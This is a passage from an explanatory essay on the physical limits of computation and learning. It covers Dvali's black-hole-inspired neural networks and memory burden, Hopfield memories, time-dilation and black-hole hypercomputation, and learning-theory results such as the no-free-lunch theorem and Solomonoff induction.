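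If the conjecture is right, reading a one-kilogram hole at its Page time would take something like 2^(10^16) steps, while the hole performs only about 2^115 operations in its lifetime. Unlike Alice, someone using the hole as a computer can wait until it has completely evaporated and nothing is left inside. A user who had captured all the radiation and knew the exact dynamics could then run them backwards in about as many steps as the hole took. That would require a second quantum computer with about 4 × 10^16 reliable qubits, able to perform 10^34 operations, and it would recover only the original input.

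## Neural networks built to store information as black holes do

Nobody can make or program a microscopic black hole, but a black hole's way of storing information might work in some other material. In *Critically excited states with enhanced memory and pattern recognition capacities*, the physicist Dvali (2017) applied a mechanism he had earlier proposed for black holes to a quantum neural network, a set of quantum units joined by connections. He calculated that the network could store an exponentially large number of patterns using almost no energy. Dvali and Osmanov call versions made of cold atoms a realistic prospect for our own civilisation.

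### One strongly excited unit

Each unit is an oscillator with an excitation level of 0, 1, 2 or any higher whole number. If Y_j is the level of unit j, the energy of the network is

H = Σ ε_j Y_j − Σ W_jk Y_j Y_k.

Here ε_j is the threshold, the energy needed to raise unit j by one level when all the others are at 0. W_jk is the strength of the connection between units j and k, which is never negative. Because of the minus sign, two excited units cost less energy together than they would separately, much as gravity lowers the energy of two masses. In Dvali's simplest case every threshold is 1 and every connection has the same small strength g/2, so that

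H = Σ Y_j − (g/2) Σ Y_j Y_k,

where the second sum leaves out j = k. Raising unit 1 to level y lowers the threshold of every other unit from 1 to 1 − gy. At y = 1/g, the threshold is zero. Physicists call units with no threshold gapless, and Dvali calls this state of the network critical.

Suppose there are four units and g is 0.01. The table gives the extra energy needed to raise some of units 2, 3 and 4 from level 0 to level 1.

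| Level of unit 1 | One unit raised | Two units raised | Three units raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.99 | 2.97 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

With unit 1 at level 100, all eight patterns of the other three units have nearly the same energy, so switching between them takes almost no energy. With 101 units and g = 1/101², the network has 2^100 such patterns, all within half a unit of energy.

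Reaching the critical state takes much more energy. Raising unit 1 to level 100 takes 100 units of energy, while without it the pattern that requires the most energy of the eight would take only 2.97. In the larger network, the critical state takes about 10,200 units, and the pattern that requires the most energy would otherwise take less than 100. The arrangement can save energy only if the user changes the pattern many times and would otherwise lose energy at each change.

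These examples fail a criterion from *Swift Memory Burden in Merging Black Holes* (Dvali, 2025), which holds that storage is energy-efficient only if the strongly excited unit, called the master mode, has less energy than the pattern would require without it. A network can meet this criterion if the units that store the pattern have much higher thresholds than the master mode. Dvali estimates that a black hole meets it by a wide margin. Ordinary waves carrying as much information as a one-kilogram black hole in the same space would need roughly 50 million times the hole's energy.

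### Entropy proportional to area

*Black Holes as Brains* (Dvali, 2018) describes a neural network whose entropy, like a black hole's, is proportional to an area. The strength of each connection is proportional to the product of the two units' thresholds, just as the gravitational attraction between two particles is proportional to the product of their energies. The connections change sign at high thresholds, which keeps the network's energy from falling without limit.

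Each unit in this network corresponds to a wave on a sphere, and waves with more ripples have higher thresholds. When the unit with the lowest threshold is excited strongly enough, a unit with original threshold ε is left with a threshold of

(ε/2)(ε/ε* − 1)²(ε/ε* + 2),

where ε* is a constant that depends on the design. This is zero when ε = ε*, so all the units that share that threshold become gapless together.

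On a sphere with three dimensions (one more than the surface of a ball), the number of waves at level k is (k + 1)². If level 10 is gapless, there are 121 gapless units. Doubling the radius while keeping ε* fixed makes level 21 gapless instead, with 484 units. The number of gapless units grows fourfold, as an area would, while the sphere's volume grows eightfold. If each gapless unit can be in any of n distinguishable states, the entropy in bits is the number of gapless units times log₂ n.

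Dvali chose the spherical symmetry that produces this result. The model shows that a network can share a black hole's area law, but it doesn't explain why black holes have one. He suggests that the enhanced storage could support the idea that brains use a similar mechanism, but he doesn't offer the biological evidence needed to show that they do. He also stresses that he is not proposing a role for quantum gravity in the brain.

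### What "pattern recognition" means

In both papers, recognition means that a pattern presented to one layer of units reappears in another. Each unit in the input layer has a connection of strength q to one gapless unit in the output layer. If an input unit starts at level X and the output unit at 0, the output's average level after time t is X sin²(qt/ħ). At t = πħ/2q, the output matches the input. (Dvali prints a time twice as long, which doesn't fit his energy function.)

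Because the units are gapless, this works for inputs with arbitrarily low energy. In the unexcited network, the thresholds block the transfer. When q is 0.01, less than a thousandth of the pattern gets through.

But the connection moves the pattern rather than copying it. The input empties as the output fills, and after an equal time the pattern is back in the input. Someone has to cut the connection at the right moment to keep the pattern in the output. The network also doesn't compare the input with anything it has stored, so it reproduces a damaged pattern as faithfully as an intact one and would not recognise a face in a blurred photograph.

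### Comparison with associative memories

An associative memory restores damaged patterns. The best-known model is the network that John Hopfield described in 1982, in which each unit is either +1 or −1. To store a set of patterns, Hopfield set the connection between two units to the product of the two units' values, averaged over all the patterns. During recall, each unit repeatedly takes the sign of the sum of its incoming signals. If a network of five units stores one pattern and one unit is flipped, all four signals to that unit push it back to its correct value. Each of the other units receives three correct signals and one wrong one, so it keeps its value.

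Storing more patterns adds noise. With P patterns in N units, the noise is typically √(P/N) times as large as the correct signal. At P = 0.14N this ratio is 0.37, which gives about 0.4% of the units the wrong sign at the first step. Above roughly this many patterns, those errors cause further errors and recall fails. A network of 1,000 units can therefore hold about 140 patterns.

Hopfield's 140 patterns and Dvali's exponential number count different things. Hopfield's network holds all 140 patterns at once and can restore any of them from a damaged version. Dvali counts the patterns that his network could hold, but it holds only one at a time (or a superposition, from which, by Holevo's theorem, a reader can get no more bits than from a single pattern). Similarly, a row of 100 light switches has 2^100 settings but stores 100 bits. With two levels per unit, 101 of Dvali's units store the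 same amount.

Making a Hopfield network quantum does not by itself raise its capacity. The simplest way to make one quantum is to apply a magnetic field at right angles to the spins that serve as its units. *Associative Memory for Quantum Entangled States* (2026) reports that this only lowers capacity, because quantum fluctuations disturb recall much as heat does.

Later classical networks reached exponential capacity. In 2016, Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield changed the energy function so that the stored pattern closest to the input counts for far more than the rest. A year later, Mete Demircigil and colleagues showed that using an exponential in the energy function lets N units recall about 2^(N/2) random patterns. The hardware has to grow with the number of patterns, because the energy function must contain every one. For 100 units, that would be about 10^15 patterns of 100 bits each. A physical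 network also needs interactions among more than two units at a time, as *High-capacity associative memory in a quantum-optical spin glass* (2025) points out.

In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that one recall step in a version of the Hopfield network with continuous values is the same calculation as attention, the operation by which a language model draws on earlier words in a text. The model scores each stored item by its similarity to a query, then averages the items, weighting each by the exponential of its score. With three items scoring 5, 1 and 1, the first gets 96% of the weight. A language model has to keep an entry for every earlier word, so the memory it needs grows with the length of the text.

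### Learning, generalisation and noise

In a Hopfield network, a rule sets the connections based on the patterns to be stored. In the 2017 paper, Dvali deliberately studies what a network can do with fixed connections. He remarks that the precise response at the critical point should help a network train itself by Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, but he doesn't work out how. He also sets learning algorithms aside in the 2018 paper.

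Neither paper discusses generalisation, the ability to respond sensibly to inputs unlike any seen before. The network can reproduce a new input, but it does not relate inputs to one another, so it could not, for instance, classify a new photograph by its subject.

The 2017 paper briefly discusses noise. If the user can change a pattern without using energy, so can a stray disturbance, because gapless units lack the energy barriers that protect bits in ordinary chips. Dvali relies on isolation instead. If the connections within the network and to its surroundings both have strengths of order g, quantum superpositions survive for a time that grows as 1/g, and heat disturbs the network only after a time that grows as 1/g². He accepts that individual biological neurons interact too strongly with their surroundings, and suggests that collective vibrations might do better. His best candidates are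 particles such as gravitons, the quanta of gravity, which have a g of about 10^-66 at a wavelength of one centimetre, though nobody has detected a single one. Neither paper includes a method for correcting errors, and an isolated memory is harder to write to and read.

### Memory burden

Stored information can, however, help to hold the network in its critical state. Dvali calls this effect memory burden. In Dvali's 2025 version of the energy function, a master mode at level n gives the network an energy of

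mn + (1 − n/N)^p E_p,

where m is the master mode's energy per level, N is its critical level, p is a positive constant and E_p is what the pattern would cost if the master mode were empty.

Suppose m is 1, N is 100, p is 2 and E_p is 500. The energy is 100 at level 100 and falls to 95 at level 90. It then rises to 100 at level 80, 175 at level 50 and 500 at level 0. A master mode that starts at level 100 and slowly loses energy to its surroundings therefore gets stuck at about level 90. With no pattern stored, it could drain completely. The effect protects the critical state but not the particular pattern, because noise can replace the pattern with another of equal energy.

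Dvali, Eisemann and colleagues found in *Black Hole Metamorphosis and Stabilization by Memory Burden* (2020) that a system can escape memory burden, but only very slowly, by rewriting the information onto other units. They concluded that a black hole must depart from Hawking's predictions by the time it has lost half its mass. After that, it either becomes extremely long-lived or breaks up in some new way.

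This conclusion rests partly on a contradiction. Halving a black hole's mass cuts its entropy to a quarter, so if none of the information has come out by then, the smaller hole cannot hold it all. But by Page's argument, information begins to emerge at the Page time, when the hole still has about 71% of its original mass. The contradiction therefore depends on treating the radiation as purely thermal for longer than that argument allows.

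If memory burden is real, black holes lighter than about 10,000 tonnes that formed in the early universe could make up all the dark matter, according to *Black Holes beyond General Relativity* (2026). By Dvali and Osmanov's formula, a black hole of that mass would normally lose half of it in about 12 minutes. *Non-Cold Dark Matter from Memory-Burdened Primordial Black Holes* (2026) also assumes that evaporation slows drastically, by an amount that depends on the black hole's entropy.

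Other physicists question whether stored information has this effect. *Why There is No Memory Burden in Holographic Space-time Models* (Banks, 2026) examines a family of quantum models in which black holes hold a great deal of frozen information yet evaporate at the usual rate. Keeping the information frozen does make decay less likely, but the hole has so many more ways to break into pieces than to stay whole that it decays anyway. The result depends on how these models define energy and causality, and the models may not describe real black holes.

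According to Ong (2026), in *The Forgetful Black Hole*, any such mechanism must write a record that lasts and affects later evaporation. Banks's models lack that effect on evaporation. Ong also calculates how much a record written during evaporation could build up. A hole with entropy S emits about S particles while losing half its mass. If each particle leaves a random change of size 1/S, the changes mostly cancel and the total is about 1/√S, or 10^-39 for a hole with the mass of the Sun. The total becomes large only if the changes push in the same direction or stay correlated over a large part of the hole's life.

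That result does not rule out the original proposal, because it does not cover information stored when the hole formed, which Dvali's argument relies on. Ong complains, however, that many astrophysical papers assume the slowdown without deriving it. Observations might help to decide, because Dvali predicts that when two black holes merge, the information they carry changes the gravitational waves they emit. He has made only preliminary estimates of the signal.

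Memory burden would also affect the black-hole computers described in the previous section. The hole might stop shrinking with much of its information still inside, before a user could collect all of the radiation.

### Read-out and laboratory tests

As in a black hole, information stored with little energy is slow to read. By Dvali and Osmanov's formula, extracting information from a unit with energy gap ε takes at least about ħ/ε, which is 7 × 10^-16 seconds for a gap of one electronvolt and about 0.7 seconds for a gap of 10^-15 electronvolts. Dvali concludes that efficient storage makes fast read-out impossible, and that the system has to leave the critical state first. Memory burden, however, opposes leaving that state. The 2018 paper notes that the resolution of the reading device limits how many levels of each unit are usable, but it does not describe such a device.

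Dvali has proposed a laboratory test of memory burden using attracting atoms confined to a ring. Most of the atoms would be at rest and act as the master mode. At a critical strength of attraction, the slowest waves around the ring become almost gapless, and experimenters could store a pattern in them. They would then check whether atoms leave the resting state more slowly when the ring holds a pattern than when it doesn't. No one appears to have published results from this test.

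The nearest experiment uses a different mechanism. A team led by Benjamin Lev at Stanford University built an associative memory from clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms that interact by exchanging light between mirrors. Each cloud acts as one unit with two states. Zaske reports in *An atom-and-photon network just found a new way to store AI memories* that networks of 16 clouds held 11.9 memories on average, compared with 3.6 for a similar Hopfield network. Recall was less robust, tolerating an average of 2.1 flipped units instead of 3.9. Unlike Dvali's network, this one restores damaged patterns. During recall, the light also pushes the clouds slightly out of place, which strengthens the connections that favour the emerging pattern. The clouds move back when the light goes off, so the network does not learn from recall.

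## Using time dilation to speed up computation

Time dilation could in principle shorten a user's wait for a long computation without making the computer itself faster. In relativity, two clocks that separate and meet again can record different amounts of time, so a user could return to a computer that has run for a thousand years while the user has aged only one. Some physicists have argued that certain black holes would make this advantage infinite and so allow hypercomputation.

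### Why the user has to travel

In the twin paradox, one twin stays at home while the other flies away at high speed and comes back younger than the first. At speed v, one year on the ship corresponds to γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) years at home. At 99.5% of the speed of light, γ is about 10.

The twins age differently because only the traveller accelerates. Without gravity, a clock that coasts between two meetings records more time than a clock that takes any other route. For the computer to have more time to work than the user spends waiting, the computer has to coast while the user accelerates.

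*The Computational Power of Minkowski Spacetime* (Biamonte, 2009) uses the Large Hadron Collider as an example. At 99.9999991% of the speed of light, the time dilation factor γ is about 7,450. If a user circled the 27-kilometre ring at this speed for half a second by their own clock, a computer on the ground would run for about an hour. The user would also have to withstand about 10^20 times the Earth's gravity.

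### The cost of the trip

Biamonte proves that a user of mass m who wants to fit N steps of computing into the time of N^(1/n) steps needs at least N^(1−1/n) mc² of energy. With n = 2, the speedup matches that of Grover's search algorithm. A search through 2^100 candidates at a billion tests per second would then take 13 days of the user's time. Accelerating a one-tonne ship to the necessary speed would take 10^35 joules, which is about eight years of the Sun's total output.

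Biamonte notes that with n above 2, a classical computer could beat a quantum one in this way. But the user could also leave a quantum computer at home and gain from both time dilation and the quantum speedup. Everyone who stayed behind would still have to wait the full time.

A rocket that carries its own fuel needs much more energy. Suppose it accelerates at 1 g for ten years, slows down for ten, and returns in the same way. The user ages 40 years while the computer runs for about 59,000 years, a gain of roughly 1,500-fold. Even if the engine turned matter entirely into light, a one-tonne ship would need about 9 × 10^17 tonnes of fuel, nearly the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. A ship that carries all its fuel from the start has to accelerate the fuel for later legs too, so the fuel it needs grows roughly as N⁴. Biamonte concludes that the energy grows in proportion to N, but he calculates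 the fuel for only one of the four legs.

At the ship's top speed, interstellar gas with one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre would hit the front with about 10^13 watts per square metre.

In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that a gain that grows exponentially with the length of the trip takes exponentially more energy. The fuel tank would have to be so large that fuel from its far end would take exponentially long to arrive. Hovering near a black hole also slows the user's clock, but escaping from exponentially close to it would take exponential energy. In Earth's weaker gravity, a computer on the summit of Everest gains only about 30 microseconds a year on a user at sea level.

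### The Unruh bound

Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, derive a limit from the Unruh effect. According to quantum field theory, an observer with acceleration a finds that empty space contains heat radiation at a temperature of

T = ħa/(2πck).

At 1 g, this is only 4 × 10^-20 kelvin, and nobody has detected the effect directly.

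In their most efficient scheme, the user leaves the computer at high speed, like a ball thrown upwards, and a constant acceleration brings the user back. If the trip takes a time τ on the user's clock, the computer gets (2c/a) sinh(aτ/2c). Dividing this by τ gives the time advantage α:

α = sinh(x)/x, where x = aτ/2c.

This is never more than e^x, so ln α is at most aτ/2c. If the user can survive temperatures only up to T, the Unruh formula limits a, and

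ln α ≤ πkTτ/ħ.

The right-hand side is πTτ in natural units, where ħ, c and k are 1. In ordinary units, it is 4.1 × 10^11 times the temperature in kelvin times the duration in seconds.

For a user who can survive 300 K for one second, ln α can be as large as 1.2 × 10^14, so the speed-up α could have about 54 trillion digits.

Energy imposes a much tighter limit. The ordinary matter in the observable universe has a mass of about 10^53 kilograms. If all of it went into accelerating a 70-kilogram user, γ would be about 10^51, and ln α could be no more than about 118. The acceleration needed for Unruh radiation at 300 K, about 7 × 10^21 g, would also kill the user. At that acceleration, no signal from more than 1.2 micrometres behind a point in the body could ever reach it, so the body could not hold together. The user in the collider ring, at 10^20 g, would experience Unruh radiation of only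 a few kelvin.

Borsten and Kim also calculate that in a universe whose expansion is accelerating, as ours seems to be, the advantage of a steadily accelerating user levels off at the user's temperature T divided by the temperature of the cosmic horizon. Sandberg and colleagues use a minimum temperature of 2.7 × 10^-30 K for the far future. At that horizon temperature, a 300 K user would gain a factor of about 10^32.

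If space closed on itself, a user could coast around it and return without accelerating, so there would be no Unruh radiation. But quantum fields in a closed space have a small energy, called Casimir energy. This energy would appear more intense the faster the user moved, which would limit the user's speed.

### A user made of information

The bound assumes the user has a body. Borsten and Kim admit an exception for a user who is pure information. A machine could scan such a user's mind, send it to a distant mirror as a light signal, and rebuild it when the signal returned. No time passes along the path of a light signal, so the user would experience no wait.

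If the user is a computer program, someone can save it, switch it off, and restart it when the other computer has finished. This gives the program any finite time advantage without a spaceship or a mirror. As with the twins, it doesn't reduce the number of steps in the computation or the energy they take, and everyone else still has to wait.

### Waiting for an endless computation

No finite speed-up would settle the halting problem, because a program that has run for a trillion years might still stop later. The user would need to be able to receive a signal from any point in a computer's infinite future. This is possible in theory in a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, named after the philosophers David Malament and Mark Hogarth. It contains a path along which a clock would tick for ever, and an event p that signals from every point on that path can reach. A user travelling along a different path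 can reach p in a finite time by their own clock.

*Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* describes an artificial example by John Earman and John Norton. They remove one point from ordinary flat spacetime and stretch the scale of time and distance around the gap, so that a path towards it becomes infinitely long.

The procedure for settling the halting problem has four steps:

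1. The user gives the computer a program and its input, and keeps a copy of both.
2. The computer runs the program along the endless path, with instructions to send a signal only if the program stops.
3. The user travels to p.
4. If a signal has arrived by then, the program stops, and the user can safely run the copy to get its output. If no signal has arrived, the program runs for ever.

This doesn't contradict Turing's proof, which concerns checkers that are ordinary programs. The scheme can determine whether ordinary programs halt, but not whether programs that use the scheme do.

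Hogarth went further and described a hierarchy of such machines. According to *The Computational Status of Physics* (2008), the most powerful could decide every statement of arithmetic.

### Rotating and charged black holes

In *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, Etesi and Németi propose using a rotating black hole, which has an inner horizon as well as an outer one. The computer stays in a stable orbit outside the black hole. The user falls through the outer horizon and reaches the inner one in a finite time, along a path that avoids the ring-shaped singularity. By then, the user has received every signal the computer will ever send them. Neither has to accelerate, because both are in free fall.

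An electrically charged black hole would also work, but one with neither spin nor charge would not, because the user would hit the singularity before the later signals arrived. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) adds that tidal forces would tear the user apart in an uncharged, non-rotating hole but are negligible in charged or slowly rotating ones.

In Etesi and Németi's main example, the computer derives the theorems of standard set theory one by one and sends a signal if it finds a contradiction. If no signal arrived, the user would know that the theory is consistent, which a consistent set theory cannot prove about itself. To rule out a false signal, the user calculates from its arrival time which theorem the computer had reached, and checks that theorem.

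The scheme needs a black hole that lasts forever, but black holes evaporate. If no signal arrives before then, the program may just have needed more time.

The inner horizon is also dangerous because the user receives the computer's endless future in a finite time, along with all the other light that ever falls into the hole, shifted to higher and higher energies. The computer can adjust its own signals to compensate, but it can't adjust the other light. Borsten and Kim cite numerical and mathematical results showing that small disturbances generally spoil the smooth geometry near the inner horizon. Malament–Hogarth spacetimes also violate the cosmic censorship hypothesis, Penrose's conjecture that such breakdowns of predictability do not occur in nature.

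Borsten and Kim consider two ways to make a black hole last. A large charge might stop the evaporation and leave a permanent remnant, but several conjectures about quantum gravity rule this out. Alternatively, someone could surround the hole with radiation at the same temperature as the hole, so that it absorbed as much as it emitted. The computer would then have to sit in that radiation. If it can survive particles with energies up to E, it lasts for a time that grows roughly as e^(E/kT), where T is the temperature of the radiation. That time can be extremely long but is still finite, so the user can't get an infinite advantage.

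However, the Unruh bound does not limit what a user can gain from a single fall. A faster fall takes less of the user's time, so ln α divided by τ can be arbitrarily large. Borsten and Kim recover the bound only as an average over a long time, and they assume that the user cannot cross the inner horizon and repeat the process in another black hole.

Their results therefore have different foundations:

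| Setting | What limits the user | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flat or expanding space | Unruh radiation | Standard quantum field theory |
| Closed space | Casimir energy | Standard theory, in a simplified model with one dimension of space |
| Anti-de Sitter space | Heat eventually destroys the computer | Standard theory, with a rough estimate of survival time |
| Rotating black hole, one fall | Evaporation, or heat around a hole kept from evaporating | Standard theory, plus conjectures that rule out permanent remnants |
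| Rotating black holes, repeated falls | The user cannot cross the inner horizon | A proposed principle of quantum gravity, supported by evidence that the horizon is unstable |

In the anti-de Sitter case, the computer travels towards the edge of space while the user stays put.

### The parallel with memory

Borsten and Kim compare their limit on time with the Bekenstein bound on memory. If a machine has diameter D, energy E and N distinguishable memory states, the two bounds are

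- ln N ≤ πED/ħc for memory, and
- ln α ≤ πkTτ/ħ for time.

The diameter corresponds to the user's waiting time, the number of memory states corresponds to the time advantage, and the factor of π is the same.

The formulas are more alike than their physical meanings. E is the machine's total energy, while kT is the typical energy of one particle of the radiation the user has to survive. For a 70-kilogram user at 300 K, these differ by a factor of about 10^39. The Bekenstein bound has a general proof, while Borsten and Kim establish the time bound case by case. They defend the memory bound with a conjecture that limits the number of particle types, although Casini's version doesn't need one.

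### Davis's criticism

The logician Martin Davis argued that hypercomputation proposals in general get an uncomputable result only by assuming something infinite or uncomputable at the start. Suppose, for example, that a rod's length, written in binary, has a 1 in the nth place if the nth program stops and a 0 if it doesn't. Measuring the rod with unlimited precision would settle the halting problem, but only because its length is already a number that no program can compute.

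In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, Davis also argues that no test could identify a hypercomputer, because any finite list of numbers it prints could be the start of a sequence that an ordinary computer can produce. Engineers might still trust the machine if they had good evidence for the physics behind it. In *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, Davis (2004) quotes Ord's view that the mathematics of such machines is worth studying whether or not anyone could build one, and that their physical possibility is a separate, open question.

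A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *can somebody explain this to me the computability* says that a Malament–Hogarth computer needs no infinitely precise measurement. That is true of the basic scheme, in which the user only has to notice whether a signal arrives. But the scheme assumes that the computer runs forever without failing or running out of memory.

Hypercomputation requires infinite memory as well as infinite time. A computer with n bits of memory has only 2^n possible states, so if it is still running after 2^n steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same cycle for ever. A larger ordinary computer could detect this in a finite time. The Bekenstein bound rules out infinite memory for any machine of finite size and energy.

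## What a machine needs in order to learn

A faster or larger computer carries out more steps of an existing program. To learn, a machine must also end up in a state that depends on facts about the world that nobody programmed into it. It has to get those facts from outside, and it needs a way to select the ones worth keeping.

### Filling a memory

Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could store about 10^31 bits. If data reached it at 10^12 bits per second, filling the memory would take about 3 × 10^11 years, more than 20 times the age of the universe. Energy would not be the obstacle, because the minimum needed to overwrite 10^31 bits at room temperature is 2.9 × 10^10 joules, which the New Carlisle data centre draws in about 28 seconds.

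Today's training sets would fill only a tiny fraction of such a memory. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, use the example of Pythia, a family of open language models from 2023 that learned from about 3 × 10^11 tokens (words or pieces of words). At 16 bits per token, the training data comes to about 5 × 10^12 bits, which would arrive in five seconds. Developers rarely publish token counts for newer models, but the computing used in training allows a rough estimate. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 100 billion weights could read at most 8 × 10^14 tokens with the 5 × 10^26 operations that went into Grok 4. Even that many tokens would fill only about a thousand-trillionth of the memory.

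The bits also have to be about something useful. The air in a large concert hall has an entropy of about 10^31 bits, so a record of each molecule's position at noon would fill the machine's memory. The record would be out of date almost immediately, and it would not help the machine predict anything it couldn't already predict from the air's temperature and pressure.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that AI systems may get past a shortage of good data by training on their own interactions with simulations and with the real world. A system can learn from a simulation only what follows from the rules its programmers included. A program that plays Go against itself can still discover consequences of those rules that no human has noticed. But a system trained on a simulated chemical plant can't learn about a reaction that the programmers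 left out, though it might learn about it from a real plant.

Storing answers is also a poor substitute for knowing how to work them out. A table with the sum of every pair of 16-digit numbers would not fit in Lloyd's memory, while a program for addition takes a few hundred bits and works for numbers of any length. Perrier (2026) proves a version of this point in *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II*. If one machine solves a class of problems faster than a machine with no knowledge of the class, the base-2 logarithm of the speed-up is at most the number of bits the faster machine holds about the structure of the class, plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, twenty such bits allow a speed-up of about a million, while a lookup table gives no speed-up on new cases. The proof assumes that a machine finds its method by trying programs in order of length, so that each known bit halves the search. This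 assumption is reasonable for blind search, but most real learning algorithms work differently.

Another drawback of raw observations is that they hardly ever repeat. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, estimates the chance of seeing the same observation twice among T observations as 1 − e^(−T²/2X), where X is the number of possible observations. A picture of 20 by 20 black or white pixels has 2^400 possible forms. If all were equally likely, a machine that looked at a billion pictures a second for a century would have a chance of about 2 × 10^-84 of seeing any picture twice. Real pictures are far from equally likely, but with any rich stream of data, a learner still has to treat many different observations as the same thing before it can notice what usually follows.

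Li goes further and argues that the heat that computing generates forces any intelligent machine to think in discrete symbols. This part of the argument is weak, because the Landauer limit allows a 20-watt brain so many erasures per second that it doesn't force the brain into any particular style of thought.

### How many examples it takes to find a rule

Suppose a learner has a finite set of candidate rules, one of which is right. It sees examples with the correct answers and picks any rule that fits them all. The number of examples that makes this reliable follows in four steps:

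1. Call a rule bad if it gives the wrong answer in more than a fraction ε of cases. Each random example then has a chance of more than ε of exposing it.
2. A particular bad rule survives m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm).
3. If there are H rules, the chance that any bad one survives is at most H e^(−εm).
4. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

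m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ))/ε.

For example, a learner might describe mushrooms by 20 yes-or-no features. Each candidate rule lists some features a poisonous mushroom must have and some it must lack, and ignores the rest. Each feature has three options, so there are 3^20 (about 3.5 billion) rules. A sample of 2,658 examples is enough to be 99% sure of finding a rule that is wrong at most 1% of the time. The learner needs at least 32 examples to identify the exact rule, because 31 yes-or-no answers have only about 2.1 billion possible combinations.

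The number is this small because the learner ruled out most possibilities in advance. Twenty features can describe about a million kinds of mushroom, and there are 2^1,048,576 ways to divide those kinds into poisonous and safe. If the learner had ruled out none of these, the formula would give 73 million examples, about 70 times the number of kinds.

A machine with n bits of memory can represent up to 2^n rules, so the number of examples in the formula grows in proportion to the memory. For 10^31 bits and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives about 7 × 10^32 examples. That many is always enough, but large neural networks often need far fewer because their training favours some rules over others.

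### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996 David Wolpert proved that no preference among rules is better than any other if all rules are equally likely. In the simplest case, each input in a finite set has a correct label of 0 or 1. A learner sees the correct labels of some inputs and predicts the others. Its error rate on the unseen inputs, averaged over every possible labelling with equal weight, is exactly one half, whatever method it uses.

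The proof pairs each labelling that gives an unseen input the label 1 with one that gives it a 0 and is otherwise identical. Both fit what the learner has seen, so any prediction for that input is right for one and wrong for the other. For example, three yes-or-no features give eight possible inputs. After seeing the labels of six, the learner still has four possible labellings for the last two. Any pair of predictions gets both right in one of the four, one right in two, and neither right in the last. A method that predicts every pattern will reverse therefore does as well, on average across all possible labellings, as one that predicts it will continue.

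The usual reply is that real problems are not an even sample of all possible ones. In an even sample, almost every rule would be a table with no pattern. Of all the ways to divide the million kinds of mushroom, fewer than one in 6 × 10^29 has a description at least 100 bits shorter than the full list. The physical world is far more regular. As Li notes, people can predict how a gas expands without tracking individual molecules, which would be impossible if its large-scale behaviour depended on every small detail.

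The reply is right, so the theorem is not an argument against superintelligence. But the theorem does show that a learner succeeds only if its preferences suit its world. Evolution gave animals some suitable preferences, and engineers build others into neural networks, but adding memory and speed does not supply them.

### The ideal learner

One answer to the no-free-lunch theorem is to favour simple rules. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that does this for sequences of bits:

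1. List every program, and give a program of L bits a weight of 2^(−L). If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1.
2. Discard the programs whose output contradicts the data so far.
3. Let the others vote on the next bit in proportion to their weights.

If a 20-bit program and a 35-bit program both fit the data but make different predictions about what comes next, the shorter one has 32,768 times the weight.

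This method, called Solomonoff induction, learns from very little data. Each wrong vote eliminates programs that hold at least half the remaining weight. If a program of K bits produces the sequence, it is never eliminated and keeps its weight of 2^(−K), so the vote can be wrong at most K times. A sequence from a 1,000-bit program would cause at most 1,000 mistakes, however long it went on.

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, extends this from predicting to acting. It considers every program that could be generating its observations and rewards, weights them by the same rule, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, use AIXI as the upper end of a scale of intelligence that runs through human-level AI and superintelligence. The scale scores an agent by its average performance on all computable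 tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. They point out that AIXI is a learning method, so it should be compared with the way a language model learns, not with the finished model. A specialised method may beat AIXI on a narrow set of tasks.

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, for much the same reason that none can solve the halting problem. Suppose someone had written the predictor as a program. A second program could then call it at every step and output the opposite of the bit it predicts, so the predictor would be wrong every time. But the second program has some fixed length K, so the predictor should make at most K mistakes on that program's output. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist. AIXI has to form the same kind of weighted prediction, so no computer can run it either.

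The obstacle arises when the programs vote on the next bit. Some programs that fit the data so far will never produce another bit, and there is no general way to tell them from programs that are merely slow. Running every program for longer adds votes, but there is still no way to know how many are to come.

Programmers can avoid this problem by limiting the length of the programs and the number of steps each may take. The computation required then doubles with every extra bit of length. At its maximum speed, Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could run every program of up to 137 bits for a billion steps each in about two-thirds of a second. But 137 bits is only about 17 characters of text. The choice of programming language also matters for programs this short, because a pattern that takes 100 bits in one language may take 1,000 in another. A practical learner therefore needs a better way to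 find good rules than trying all the short ones.

### The physics of remembering and predicting

Learning also uses energy. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, considered any physical system that responds to a changing signal, such as a molecule in a cell. The system's state contains some information about the current value of the signal, which they call its memory, and some about the next value, which they call its predictive power. They proved that when the signal changes, the average energy lost is

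W = kT ln 2 × (memory − predictive power),

with both quantities in bits. They call the difference "useless nostalgia". As the system then settles into a new state, it can lose more energy, so the nostalgia gives a minimum for the total.

Suppose a signal is either 0 or 1 and repeats its last value 90% of the time. A system that records the current value perfectly stores one bit, which reduces the uncertainty about the next value by 0.53 bits. The other 0.47 bits are nostalgia, information that doesn't help predict the next value, and the system must dissipate at least 1.3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature because of it. The whole bit would be wasted if the signal were a series of coin tosses, and none of it would be if the signal never changed.

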